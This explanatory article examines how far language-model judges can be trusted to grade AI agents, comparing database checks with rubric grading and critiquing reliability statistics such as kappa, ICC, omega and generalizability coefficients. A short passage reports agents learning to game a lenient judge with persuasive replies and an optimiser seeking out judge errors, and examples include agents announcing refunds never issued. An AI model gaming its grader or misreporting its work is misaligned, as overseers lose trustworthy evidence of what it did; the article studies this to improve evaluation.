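# When AI judges can be trusted to grade other AI agents' work

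## Two ways to grade an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task, such as changing records in a company's database, editing a software project or filling in forms on a website. Developers have two automatic ways to check whether the agent succeeded. They can write a program that checks the result, or they can ask another language model to grade the work. A language model in that role is called a *model judge*, or judge for short. Researchers also use the term "LLM-as-a-judge".

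Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, often come with checking programs because their designers know the right result of each task in advance. A company whose agent serves real customers usually has no such answer key and relies on a judge. The two kinds of verdict often differ, although Im (2026) notes in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that people treat them as interchangeable in practice. How much the difference matters depends on how the grade is used.

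### What an agent leaves behind

When an agent stops, it leaves an end state, which is whatever it changed, such as database rows or application settings. Some tasks also call for files, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and the agent usually sends the user a final reply. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and replies on the task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues write the trajectory as $\tau=(s_0,a_1,s_1,\ldots,a_T,s_T)$ in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), where each $a_t$ is an action such as a click and each $s_t$ is a screenshot. The number of steps, $T$, ranges from a handful for a simple form to hundreds for a long task.

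An agent's reply can contradict the end state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". The outcome, though, is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### One refund, two graders

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to cancel an order and refund the card used to pay for it. The shop's agent can look up orders, cancel them, issue refunds and write to the customer. Its policy allows a cancellation only if the order hasn't shipped and the customer has confirmed. This task is invented, but it resembles the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on simulated customer service.

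A program grades the run by querying the database afterwards. It checks that the order's status is "cancelled", that there is exactly one refund, for the full amount, to the original card, and that no other row changed. Such a program is a *deterministic oracle*, meaning that it always gives the same verdict for the same input. The term "oracle" comes from software testing, where it means any mechanism that decides whether a test passed. An oracle's verdict can still be wrong, because the programmer may have specified the wrong expected state.

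Yao and colleagues compare the whole final database with the single state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. They also search the agent's messages for required strings, such as a sum of money the customer asked about. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, so a run must pass both. Grading end states is attractive because the agent may take any route to the right one. But *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to build harder benchmarks of this type, notes that the check overlooks efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

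A judge grades the same run by checking the transcript against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For the refund, the criteria might be that the agent got confirmation before it cancelled, sent the money to the original card, and told the customer in its reply what had happened. Real rubrics are often about this short. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, experts wrote between 1 and 10 true-or-false criteria per task, with a mean of 4.06.

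A grader then needs a rule for turning the marks into a grade. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, passes a run only if every criterion passes. Rosset and colleagues give each run two separate results. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available on the criteria that applied. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full process credit but fails on outcome. The process score may be informative, but someone who wants a substitute for the database query needs the outcome verdict.

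The two graders miss different failures:

| What the agent did | Database query | Judge with the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Announced the refund but never issued it | Fails the run | Can catch it if the transcript includes tool calls |
| Refunded a gift card instead of the original card | Fails the run | Can catch it if the transcript shows which card paid |
| Cancelled an order that had already shipped | Fails the run | Can miss it, especially without the policy |
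| Cancelled without asking for confirmation | Passes the run | Can catch it if the rubric or policy mentions confirmation |
| Disclosed another customer's address | Passes the run | Can catch it |

Im recorded an airline case similar to the shipped order. A customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy did not allow it. The program failed the run because the database no longer matched the expected state. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

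Checking only the final database can also miss mistakes in how the agent behaved. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their program's check may be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database correct. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks. It compares databases in every task and adds a yes-or-no rubric in 30 of them, for requirements such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification from the customer. Anthropic also sketches a refund test that combines a query of the refund's status, a check for the identity-verification call, and a rubric for empathy and clarity.

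Part of the judge's disadvantage comes from what developers give it. The judge in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, receives the agent's files, its final reply, the task prompt and a weighted rubric. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes plain judges as passive observers that assess how correct a response looks, and contrasts them with newer judges that can query system state or run code. The judge in *ShellBench* inspects the final workspace or application on 90 of 100 tasks, while code tests grade the other ten. A judge with access to the shop's database could find the missing refund itself, but it would still have to decide to look and then read the row correctly.

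### Scores, pairs and reference answers

A judge can score one run against a rubric, or it can compare two runs and pick the better one. A comparison produces a winner even when both runs fail, as when one agent refunds the wrong card and another refunds nobody. It also requires a second run, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that many open-ended tasks don't offer one. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, expected single scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

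A judge may also work with or without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of school-level mathematics and found that it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, the count fell to 6. When they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the count fell to 3. This suggests that GPT-4 could often solve the problems but was misled by the wrong answers it was grading. For the refund, a reference would be the expected database state or a list of the correct actions. Anyone who has that can usually write the query as well, so a program could often do much of the grading on the tasks where a reference would help a judge most.

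Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, express all these variants in one formula, $\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$. The evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ is text that the model generates from the work $x$ combined with a context $C$, which includes the prompt. The formula is very general, but it shows that the rubric's wording and the choice of model are both parts of the grader, so changing either one produces a different grader.

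### Why judges spread

Before language models could grade, evaluators of open-ended text chose between experts, who are expensive, and automatic metrics that count the words a text shares with a reference. Agents are harder still to evaluate because many of their tasks, such as writing a sound legal memo, have no end state that a program can check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study, asked about evaluation methods for 31 deployed agents. People checked the work of 74% of them, AI judges 52% and rule-based programs 42%, with some agents checked in more than one way. Coding was the rare field with quick automatic checks, since code can be compiled and tested. One team whose agent handled insurance learned of its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

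Human grading is slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from 44 occupations and took over an hour on average for each comparison. Dev and colleagues found in several tests that an AI judge with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise benchmark developers to validate a judge against domain experts before deploying it.

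The early evidence for AI judges came from grading chat answers. Zheng and colleagues collected answers to 80 two-turn questions from six models and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its pick when the order of the answers was swapped. If both are counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, compared with 33% for random voting. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

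This result was good for its purpose, which was to predict which chat answer people prefer. But whether a refund reached the customer's card is a matter of fact, and a judge that shares people's taste in replies may also share their willingness to believe a confident one. Even on professional documents, where preference is a more relevant measure, Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

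### What counts as a valid substitute

To test a grader, an evaluator needs a *gold label*, the verdict treated as correct. It may come from a careful program or from expert reviewers, and it can be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers validate judges against human judgment while disagreeing about what human judgment is and how to collect it. Still, without some gold label, nobody can separate the agent's mistakes from the grader's. *Grading the Grader* (2026), which examined automated grades on 153 data-analysis tasks, warns that developers may then optimise the wrong thing.

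A grader compared against gold labels has two error rates. The *false-accept rate* is the share of failed work that it passes, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of successful work that it fails. High overall agreement can hide a high rate of either error. If 95 of 100 refunds succeed, a judge that passes everything agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time but has a false-accept rate of 100%. In practice, Rosset and colleagues found false-accept rates of at least 45% and 22% for two established judges of web agents.

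A judge is a *valid substitute* for a stated use if it leads to the same decisions as the correct grade would. Most uses don't need perfect agreement on every run, so whoever relies on the judge has to say how many wrong decisions are tolerable. A judge that repeats its verdicts is reliable, but it may still not be valid, meaning right for the purpose. The stated use also has to specify the kind of work and the exact judge. *Dear Algo* (2026), a report on a search and recommendation system, applies validation to the whole combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, one judge met a statistical standard for replacing an expert on solutions written by humans but failed it on solutions written by language models.

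The least demanding use of an AI judge is sorting work for human review. Among the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production*, those that use judges send low-confidence cases to experts and also sample the high-confidence ones. A false reject takes some of an expert's time, and a false accept may get through, though the team has a chance to notice it in the sample.

A judge can be quite wrong about single runs and still rank two agents correctly if its error rates are the same for both, but unequal error rates can reverse the ranking. Let $p$ be an agent's true success rate, $\alpha$ the judge's false-accept rate and $\beta$ its false-reject rate. The judge then passes a share $p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$ of the runs. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=0.30$ and $\beta=0.05$ for both agents. An agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 69%, and one that succeeds 50% of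 the time scores 62.5%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. If the weaker agent writes more persuasive replies and the judge wrongly accepts half of its failures, its score rises to 72.5% and it ranks first.

At a *gate*, the grade decides whether work goes through, for example whether a new version of the agent ships or a refund request counts as closed. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes organisations that run thousands of judge-graded tests on software changes without waiting for human review. In this setting, the size of the judge's error rates matters even when the rates are the same for every system. With the same illustrative rates, about 17% of the better agent's runs that the judge passes are failures, and no one reviews them afterwards.

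A judge's errors matter most when its score is used as a training reward, which You and colleagues list among the main uses of judges. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so if a warm closing message persuades the judge that an unissued refund went through, the agent can learn to write warm closing messages. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on systems that improve themselves automatically, accepts judges as the only scalable way to evaluate meaning, but reports that its search process "did not tolerate the error but sought it out". A false-accept rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate afterwards, because the agent no longer produces the same kind of work.

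## What reliability coefficients say about a judge

Psychologists and exam boards developed statistics called reliability coefficients to study unreliable human graders long before language models existed. Researchers now apply them to model judges. The coefficients measure different things, and several don't use the correct verdict in their calculation.

| Coefficient | What it measures | What it compares the judge with |
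|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often two verdicts match | Gold labels or another grader |
| Cohen's kappa | Matches beyond those expected by chance | Gold labels or another grader |
| Intraclass correlation | Whether scores agree in order, or also in level | Gold scores, another grader or the judge's own repeats |
| KR-20, Cronbach's alpha, McDonald's omega | Whether several marks for the same work rise and fall together | The judge's other marks |
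| Generalizability coefficients | Whether scores would survive a change of prompt, model or repeat | Other prompts, models and repeats |

### One hundred refund runs

Suppose the online shop queries its database after 100 refund runs and finds that 80 succeeded. A judge then grades the same 100 transcripts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund succeeded | 78 | 2 | 80 |
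| Refund failed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of runs on which the two verdicts match, here $p_o=(78+8)/100=86\%$. A judge that passed everything would already reach 80%, so *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach if each kept its own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The database passes 80% of the runs and the judge passes 90%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, and $\kappa=0.12/0.26\approx0.46$. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

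Kappa is the better summary, but it doesn't show that this judge's main fault is accepting failed work. The judge passes 12 of the 20 failed refunds, a false-accept rate of 60%, while its false-reject rate is only 2.5%. A shop that closed cases whenever the judge passed them would close the case for most of the customers whose refund had failed.

Agreement and kappa also depend on how often the agent succeeds. If the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates stay the same but the agent succeeds half the time, agreement drops to 69% and kappa to about 0.38. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, agreement rises to 95% and kappa is about 0.40.

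### Scores on a scale

When a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, exact matches are too strict a test, because a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) takes account of distance. It compares the variation between pieces of work with the variation between graders of the same piece. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, used two versions of it to compare four judges with human experts on replies to people seeking mental-health support. For $n$ pieces of work and $k$ graders,

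$$\text{ICC}(C,1)=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E}$$

$$\text{ICC}(A,1)=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_C-MS_E)}$$

Here $MS_R$ is the mean square for differences between pieces of work, $MS_C$ the mean square for differences between the graders' average levels, and $MS_E$ the mean square for the remaining variation. ICC(C,1) measures consistency, so it isn't lowered when one grader is always one point more generous than another. ICC(A,1) measures absolute agreement and is lowered by such a difference. If a judge's scores were always one point higher than an expert's, and the expert's scores had a variance of 1, ICC(C,1) would be 1 and ICC(A,1) would be 0.67.

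The two versions can differ widely. For GPT-4o's ratings of empathy, Badawi and colleagues found an ICC(C,1) of 0.835 but an ICC(A,1) of 0.288, because the judge scored about 0.8 points above the experts. A team might use such a judge to rank chat models by empathy, but a pass mark of 4 would be easier to reach with the judge than with the experts. Even the ranking is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 0.835 runs from 0.331 to 0.891. The researchers also averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before computing the coefficients, so the high values show how well judges order nine models, not how well a judge scores a single reply.

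A published ICC may also describe the average of several raters' scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes ICC(A,1), for a single rater, from ICC(A,k), for the mean of $k$ raters. ICC(A,k) is normally higher because averaging cancels some of the noise. A team that will deploy one judge and call it once needs ICC(A,1).

### Repeating a verdict

The *internal-consistency* coefficients treat several marks for the same piece of work like several questions on an exam. They measure whether the marks rise and fall together. For $K$ marks, *Cronbach's alpha* is

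$$\alpha=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of mark $j$ across the pieces of work and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the totals. When the marks move together, the totals spread out much more than the single marks do, and alpha approaches 1. *KR-20*, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, is alpha for marks of 0 or 1. In that case $\sigma_j^2=p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of the work that passes mark $j$.

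*McDonald's omega* does not need alpha's assumption that every mark reflects the common factor equally strongly. With uncorrelated errors it is

$$\omega=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2+\sum_i\theta_{ii}}$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly mark $i$ depends on the common factor, and $\theta_{ii}$ is the variance of that mark's error. The common factor is whatever the marks share, which may not be the quality of the work.

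The marks can be the criteria on a checklist or repeats of one verdict. With repeats, the coefficient measures retest reliability. If the refund judge grades all 100 transcripts ten times and makes the same 14 mistakes each time, each repeat passes 90% of the transcripts and has a variance of 0.09. Ninety transcripts get 10 passes in total and the other ten get 0, so the variance of the totals is 9, and KR-20 is $\frac{10}{9}(1-\frac{0.9}{9})=1$. A judge that changed its verdict on one or two transcripts between repeats would score just below 1. Either judge would still pass about 60% of the failed refunds.

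In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) introduced omega as a test for model judges. They had three small models pick the best of five answers and repeated every judgment 100 times. At temperature 0, which removes almost all randomness from a model's output, omega was exactly 1 for every judge on every benchmark. At higher temperatures it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The verdicts were letters from A to E with no natural order, which makes them awkward to use in the factor model that omega assumes. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty discounted the perfect scores because fixing the randomness only reproduces a single draw from the model, and they wrote that a reliable model "can be consistently wrong".

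A retest can make a judge look more consistent than it is if the repeats are stored replies rather than new judgments. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments and found that 99.8% of the repeats were at first identical to the byte, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier replies and returned them. Anyone who hadn't checked the response identifiers would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

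### An omega of 0.996

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used omega to defend their use of an AI judge. They ran simulated metal markets with language models as the buyers and sellers. GPT-4.1-mini then read the sellers' reasoning and scored how much they were trying to coordinate, from 1 to 4. To check the judge, they sampled 500 rounds and had it score each one ten times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.1.

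The team obtained an omega of 0.996 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.995. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but handles ordered scores and any number of raters, was 0.948. They concluded that "meaningful judgment reliability can be achieved without human raters" if the prompt is well calibrated, and that the result supported using the judge to measure coordination.

If reliability means repeatability, the first claim is correct, because checking whether a model repeats itself doesn't require a human. Much of the 0.995 alpha also comes from adding up ten scores. If single scores correlate with each other at about 0.948, the standard formula for the alpha of a total gives $10\times0.948/(1+9\times0.948)\approx0.995$. By the same formula, ten scores that correlate at only 0.5 have an alpha of 0.91.

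The second claim doesn't follow. The refund judge, which repeats its mistakes, would have done slightly better on this check than GPT-4.1-mini did. A judge that mistook ordinary caution about price cuts for coordination would also pass, as long as it made the mistake every time. The check used no gold labels, so it could not distinguish these judges from a good one.

The market data give some independent support for the judge's scores. When sellers could message each other, their coordination scores were higher and their asking prices stayed above the competitive level. The results for sellers who couldn't message each other are harder to interpret. The judge still found cooperative tendencies in their reasoning, but after the first ten rounds their prices were no longer above the competitive level. These sellers may have tried to coordinate and failed, or the judge may have read too much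 into their notes. A sample of rounds labelled by people could have helped settle which.

### Twenty-one judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured agreement, consistency and bias in the same judges. The study tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges picked the better of two answers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench, the set of chat questions from Zheng and colleagues, records which answer people preferred. JudgeBench labels which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

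On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie). Chance agreement of that size can't explain the whole gap, because with $p_e=1/3$, an agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78. For kappa to be 0.48 at the same raw agreement, chance agreement would have to be about 71%.

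Much of the difference probably comes from how ties are handled. The raw agreement figure leaves out items that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues' older results for GPT-4 fit this explanation. With ties included, agreement was 66% against a chance level of 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49. The warning about raw agreement still holds, but part of the inflation comes from leaving out ties, which are the hard cases.

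A judge's rank on one benchmark also did not reliably predict its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is probably more relevant to agents because it tests whether judges can identify correct answers, while MT-Bench tests whether they match human preferences, and whether an agent completed its task is closer to a question of correctness. However, JudgeBench's items aren't agent trajectories.

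The researchers also tested 16 of the judges for consistency, with stored replies switched off, and for *position bias*, the dependence of a verdict on the order of the answers. They define it as $|P(A\text{ wins})-0.5|$, where A is the answer shown first and the judge sees every pair in both orders. Compare two of the judges:

| Judge | Retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
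|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Qwen had the highest retest reliability, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time, which helps a judge give the same verdict on a retest. Only one other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined a retest reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10, so high consistency is not itself a sign of bias, but it doesn't rule bias out. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a judge report kappa first, swap the order of the answers, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two benchmarks with different kinds of label.

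Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, similarly found that more repeatable scores did not necessarily match experts' scores more closely. Four models released in 2026 each rated 18 simulated counselling sessions three times. The ICC between repeats ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the aspect of the session being rated. On a five-point scale, all four models rated the sessions' overall quality more than a point higher than a panel of 15 counselling experts did.

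### One judge under one prompt

Many teams have a judge grade each answer against a checklist only once. They can still compute KR-20 across the criteria, without any gold labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what the result means. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 210 short answers to science questions, each against a checklist of ten statements. Zhu knew the correct verdict on every statement because Zhu had built the answers by including or omitting statements, often replacing an omitted one with a similar but wrong sentence.

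The judge returned usable output for 180 answers and got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. Nearly all its errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected 0.1% of those present. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on a set of entirely correct verdicts.

A flawless grader would also have a KR-20 of about 0.52, so the coefficient doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. The two values are close partly by luck. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered the judge's KR-20 to about 0.47, but its errors clustered within answers and questions, which pushed the coefficient back up. The sample is also small, with 13 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.073 to +0.074. The conclusion still holds because the flawless grader's value doesn't depend on the judge.

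Zhu then simulated other sets of answers. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 averaged 0.01 when all the answers had the same underlying quality and 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. KR-20 was nearly the same for a judge that erred 10% of the time on a moderately varied set (0.451) and one that erred 20% of the time on a more varied set (0.457). KR-20 rises when answers vary more in quality because it is a ratio whose numerator includes real differences in quality.

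The reason KR-20 can't isolate the judge is that the judge never changes. To estimate how much a grader contributes to the variation in a set of marks, a researcher needs marks from more than one grader, or from one grader under more than one instruction. Here the data have only two dimensions, the answers and the criteria. A mark for answer $i$ on criterion $j$ breaks down as

$$X_{ij}=\mu+a_i+c_j+e_{ij}$$

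with an overall mean, an effect of the answer, an effect of the criterion and a remainder. The judge has no term, so its errors end up in the others. General leniency raises $\mu$. Errors that recur across one answer look like a difference in that answer's quality, and errors that recur on one criterion make it look easier or harder. The rest go into the remainder. If the refund judge gives every criterion the benefit of the doubt whenever the agent signs off warmly, the warm runs simply look like better runs.

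### Changing the prompt and the model

*Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers developed for exams with several raters and tasks, gives the judge a term by varying it. Classical test theory has a single error term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, while generalizability theory divides error by source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to a design in which several models score every response under several wordings of the same rubric, more than once:

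$$X_{pqmr}=\mu+u_p+u_{pq}+u_{pm}+u_{pqm}+u_q+u_m+u_{qm}+u_{r:pqm,e}$$

The letters stand for the response ($p$), the prompt wording ($q$), the model ($m$) and the repeat ($r$). Each term has a variance component, written $\sigma^2$ with the same subscript. The signal is $\sigma_p^2$, the variation between responses that is shared across all conditions. A large $\sigma_m^2$ means that some models give lower scores on average than others. A large $\sigma_{pm}^2$ means that the models rank the responses differently.

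Two coefficients summarise the components. For one prompt, one model and one repeat, the error that can change the order of responses is $\sigma_\delta^2=\sigma_{pq}^2+\sigma_{pm}^2+\sigma_{pqm}^2+\sigma_{r:pqm,e}^2$. With more conditions, each component shrinks in proportion to the number of conditions that the scores average over. The *generalizability coefficient* is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_\delta^2}$$

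and it suits rankings. The *dependability coefficient* $\Phi$ has the same form, but it also counts differences in severity ($\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_{qm}^2$) as error. It suits pass marks, because a severe judge fails more work even if it orders the work correctly.

Kishore's example uses invented scores for 120 written requests by learners of English, from three models, four prompts and five repeats, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence about real judges. The signal is 1.089, and the error components for prompts, models, both together and repeats are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. If a researcher only repeats one prompt on one model, the first three errors stay the same every time and get counted as signal, which gives an apparent reliability of $1.367/1.475=0.93$. Counting them as error gives $E\rho^2=1.089/1.475=0.74$ and a $\Phi$ of 0.67. Five repeats raise $E\rho^2$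 only to 0.78, whereas three models with one repeat each raise it to 0.87.

Kishore also planted a flaw in the data by making all the models reward longer responses. None of the reliability coefficients revealed it, and the averaged model scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human raters' average. The flaw appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with response length. An error shared by every prompt and model counts as signal in these coefficients, so varying the judge solves only part of the problem Zhu describes.

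Anand's 350,000 judgments are real, and they concern the comparison of whole systems. The relevant component is then $\sigma_{sj}^2$, the tendency of particular judges to favour particular systems. If a team uses one judge and keeps adding test questions, reliability approaches a ceiling:

$$E\rho^2\to\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Adding questions reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions, but not the error that comes from one judge's preferences. This puts a ceiling on how much reliability more questions can provide. On MT-Bench, with scores from 0 to 5, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current models alone. The other three question sets had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93 with the current models. When the judges compared two answers directly, the ceiling rose to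 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If two agents write in different styles and the judge prefers one style, adding tasks won't correct for that preference, but adding a second judge might.

A team with only one judge can still vary the instruction. Zhu proposes having the judge grade the same responses under at least three paraphrases of the instruction, with the checklist unchanged. In simulations, this detected sensitivity to wording even in a judge that never changed its verdict under a fixed prompt. A plain retest would give that judge a coefficient of 1. However, three paraphrases give only a rough estimate. When $\Phi$ averaged 0.865, most individual simulated studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99.

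### The dependability index at a pass mark

A version of the dependability coefficient looks made for gates, because it takes the pass mark $\lambda$ into account. With $\mu$ as the average score and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ as the error that matters for absolute decisions, it is

$$\Phi(\lambda)=\frac{\sigma_p^2+(\mu-\lambda)^2}{\sigma_p^2+(\mu-\lambda)^2+\sigma_\Delta^2}$$

Since the index lies between 0 and 1 and rises when scores are far from the pass mark, a reader could easily take it for the probability of a correct pass or fail. Zhu computed it from the checklist verdicts and compared it with the judge's actual accuracy:

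| Statements needed to pass | Judge's accuracy | $\Phi(\lambda)$, judge's verdicts | $\Phi(\lambda)$, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 |

The index is far below the judge's accuracy at every pass mark, and even for the correct verdicts, whose accuracy is 1, it is never above 0.68. At pass marks of 4 and 5, it is higher for the judge than for the correct verdicts, probably because the judge is lenient. Under the formula, the index rises as the average total moves away from the pass mark. The correct totals average 5.51, and the judge's leniency adds 0.46, which moves the average further from a pass mark of 4 or 5 and closer to 6 or 7.

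The Livingston–Lewis method, an older way to estimate classification accuracy, has a related problem. It estimates whether a pass would hold with a different sample of checklist statements, and it gave the correct verdicts an accuracy of only 0.75 to 0.85. That estimate may be useful for evaluating a checklist, but a team that cares about these particular criteria needs to know how accurately the judge applies them.

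### Item response theory and the 0.7 cut-off

*Item response theory* models each score as the product of two things: a hidden quality of the person or work under test, and the properties of the question. Exam designers use it to tell a hard question from a weak class. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat each version of a judge's prompt as a question. They use the original prompt and three slight variants, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. If $Y_{pj}$ is the score that the judge gives sample $j$ under prompt $p$, the logarithm of the odds that this score is at least $k$ is

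$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{pj}\ge k)}{P(Y_{pj}<k)}=\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})$$

where $\theta_j$ is the sample's hidden quality, $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the prompt separates good samples from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more becomes an even bet.

The case for this model is that raw scores mix up the judge and the work. If scores change when the prompt changes, the model can attribute the change to the prompt's thresholds or its sharpness while the quality of the samples stays fixed. It also suits ordered scores, which generalizability theory treats as evenly spaced numbers. Choi and colleagues derive two measures from it. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, is the relative variation, from one prompt to the next, in how much hidden quality varies among samples with the same score, and they want it below 0.1. Marginal reliability is

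$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

the variance of the estimated qualities divided by itself plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They require $\rho$ above 0.7, a convention from psychological testing, and interpret a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

None of the seven judges tested met both standards on every criterion. The two measures identified different faults. Judges of generated images distinguished sharply between images under any one prompt, with a $\rho$ of 0.80 to 0.96, but were sensitive to trivial edits, with a $C_V$ of 0.16 to 1.32.

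Zhu objects to the 0.7 cut-off for the same reason as to KR-20, since $\rho$ also depends on how much the samples vary in quality. If the uncertainty stays at 0.3 while the variance in quality falls from 0.7 to 0.35, $\rho$ drops from 0.70 to 0.54 even though the judge hasn't changed. Varying the prompt, as Choi and colleagues do, shows how sensitive the judge is to wording, but $\rho$ still depends on the samples.

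Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. GPT-4o had a $\rho$ of 0.92 for the relevance of summaries and 0.48 for whether a chat reply was understandable. All seven judges had a $\rho$ between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability. It seems unlikely that none of the seven can tell whether a sentence makes sense. More likely, their scores were low because the criterion allowed only a yes or a no, and perhaps because most of the replies were understandable. When the researchers replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, GPT-4o's $\rho$ rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

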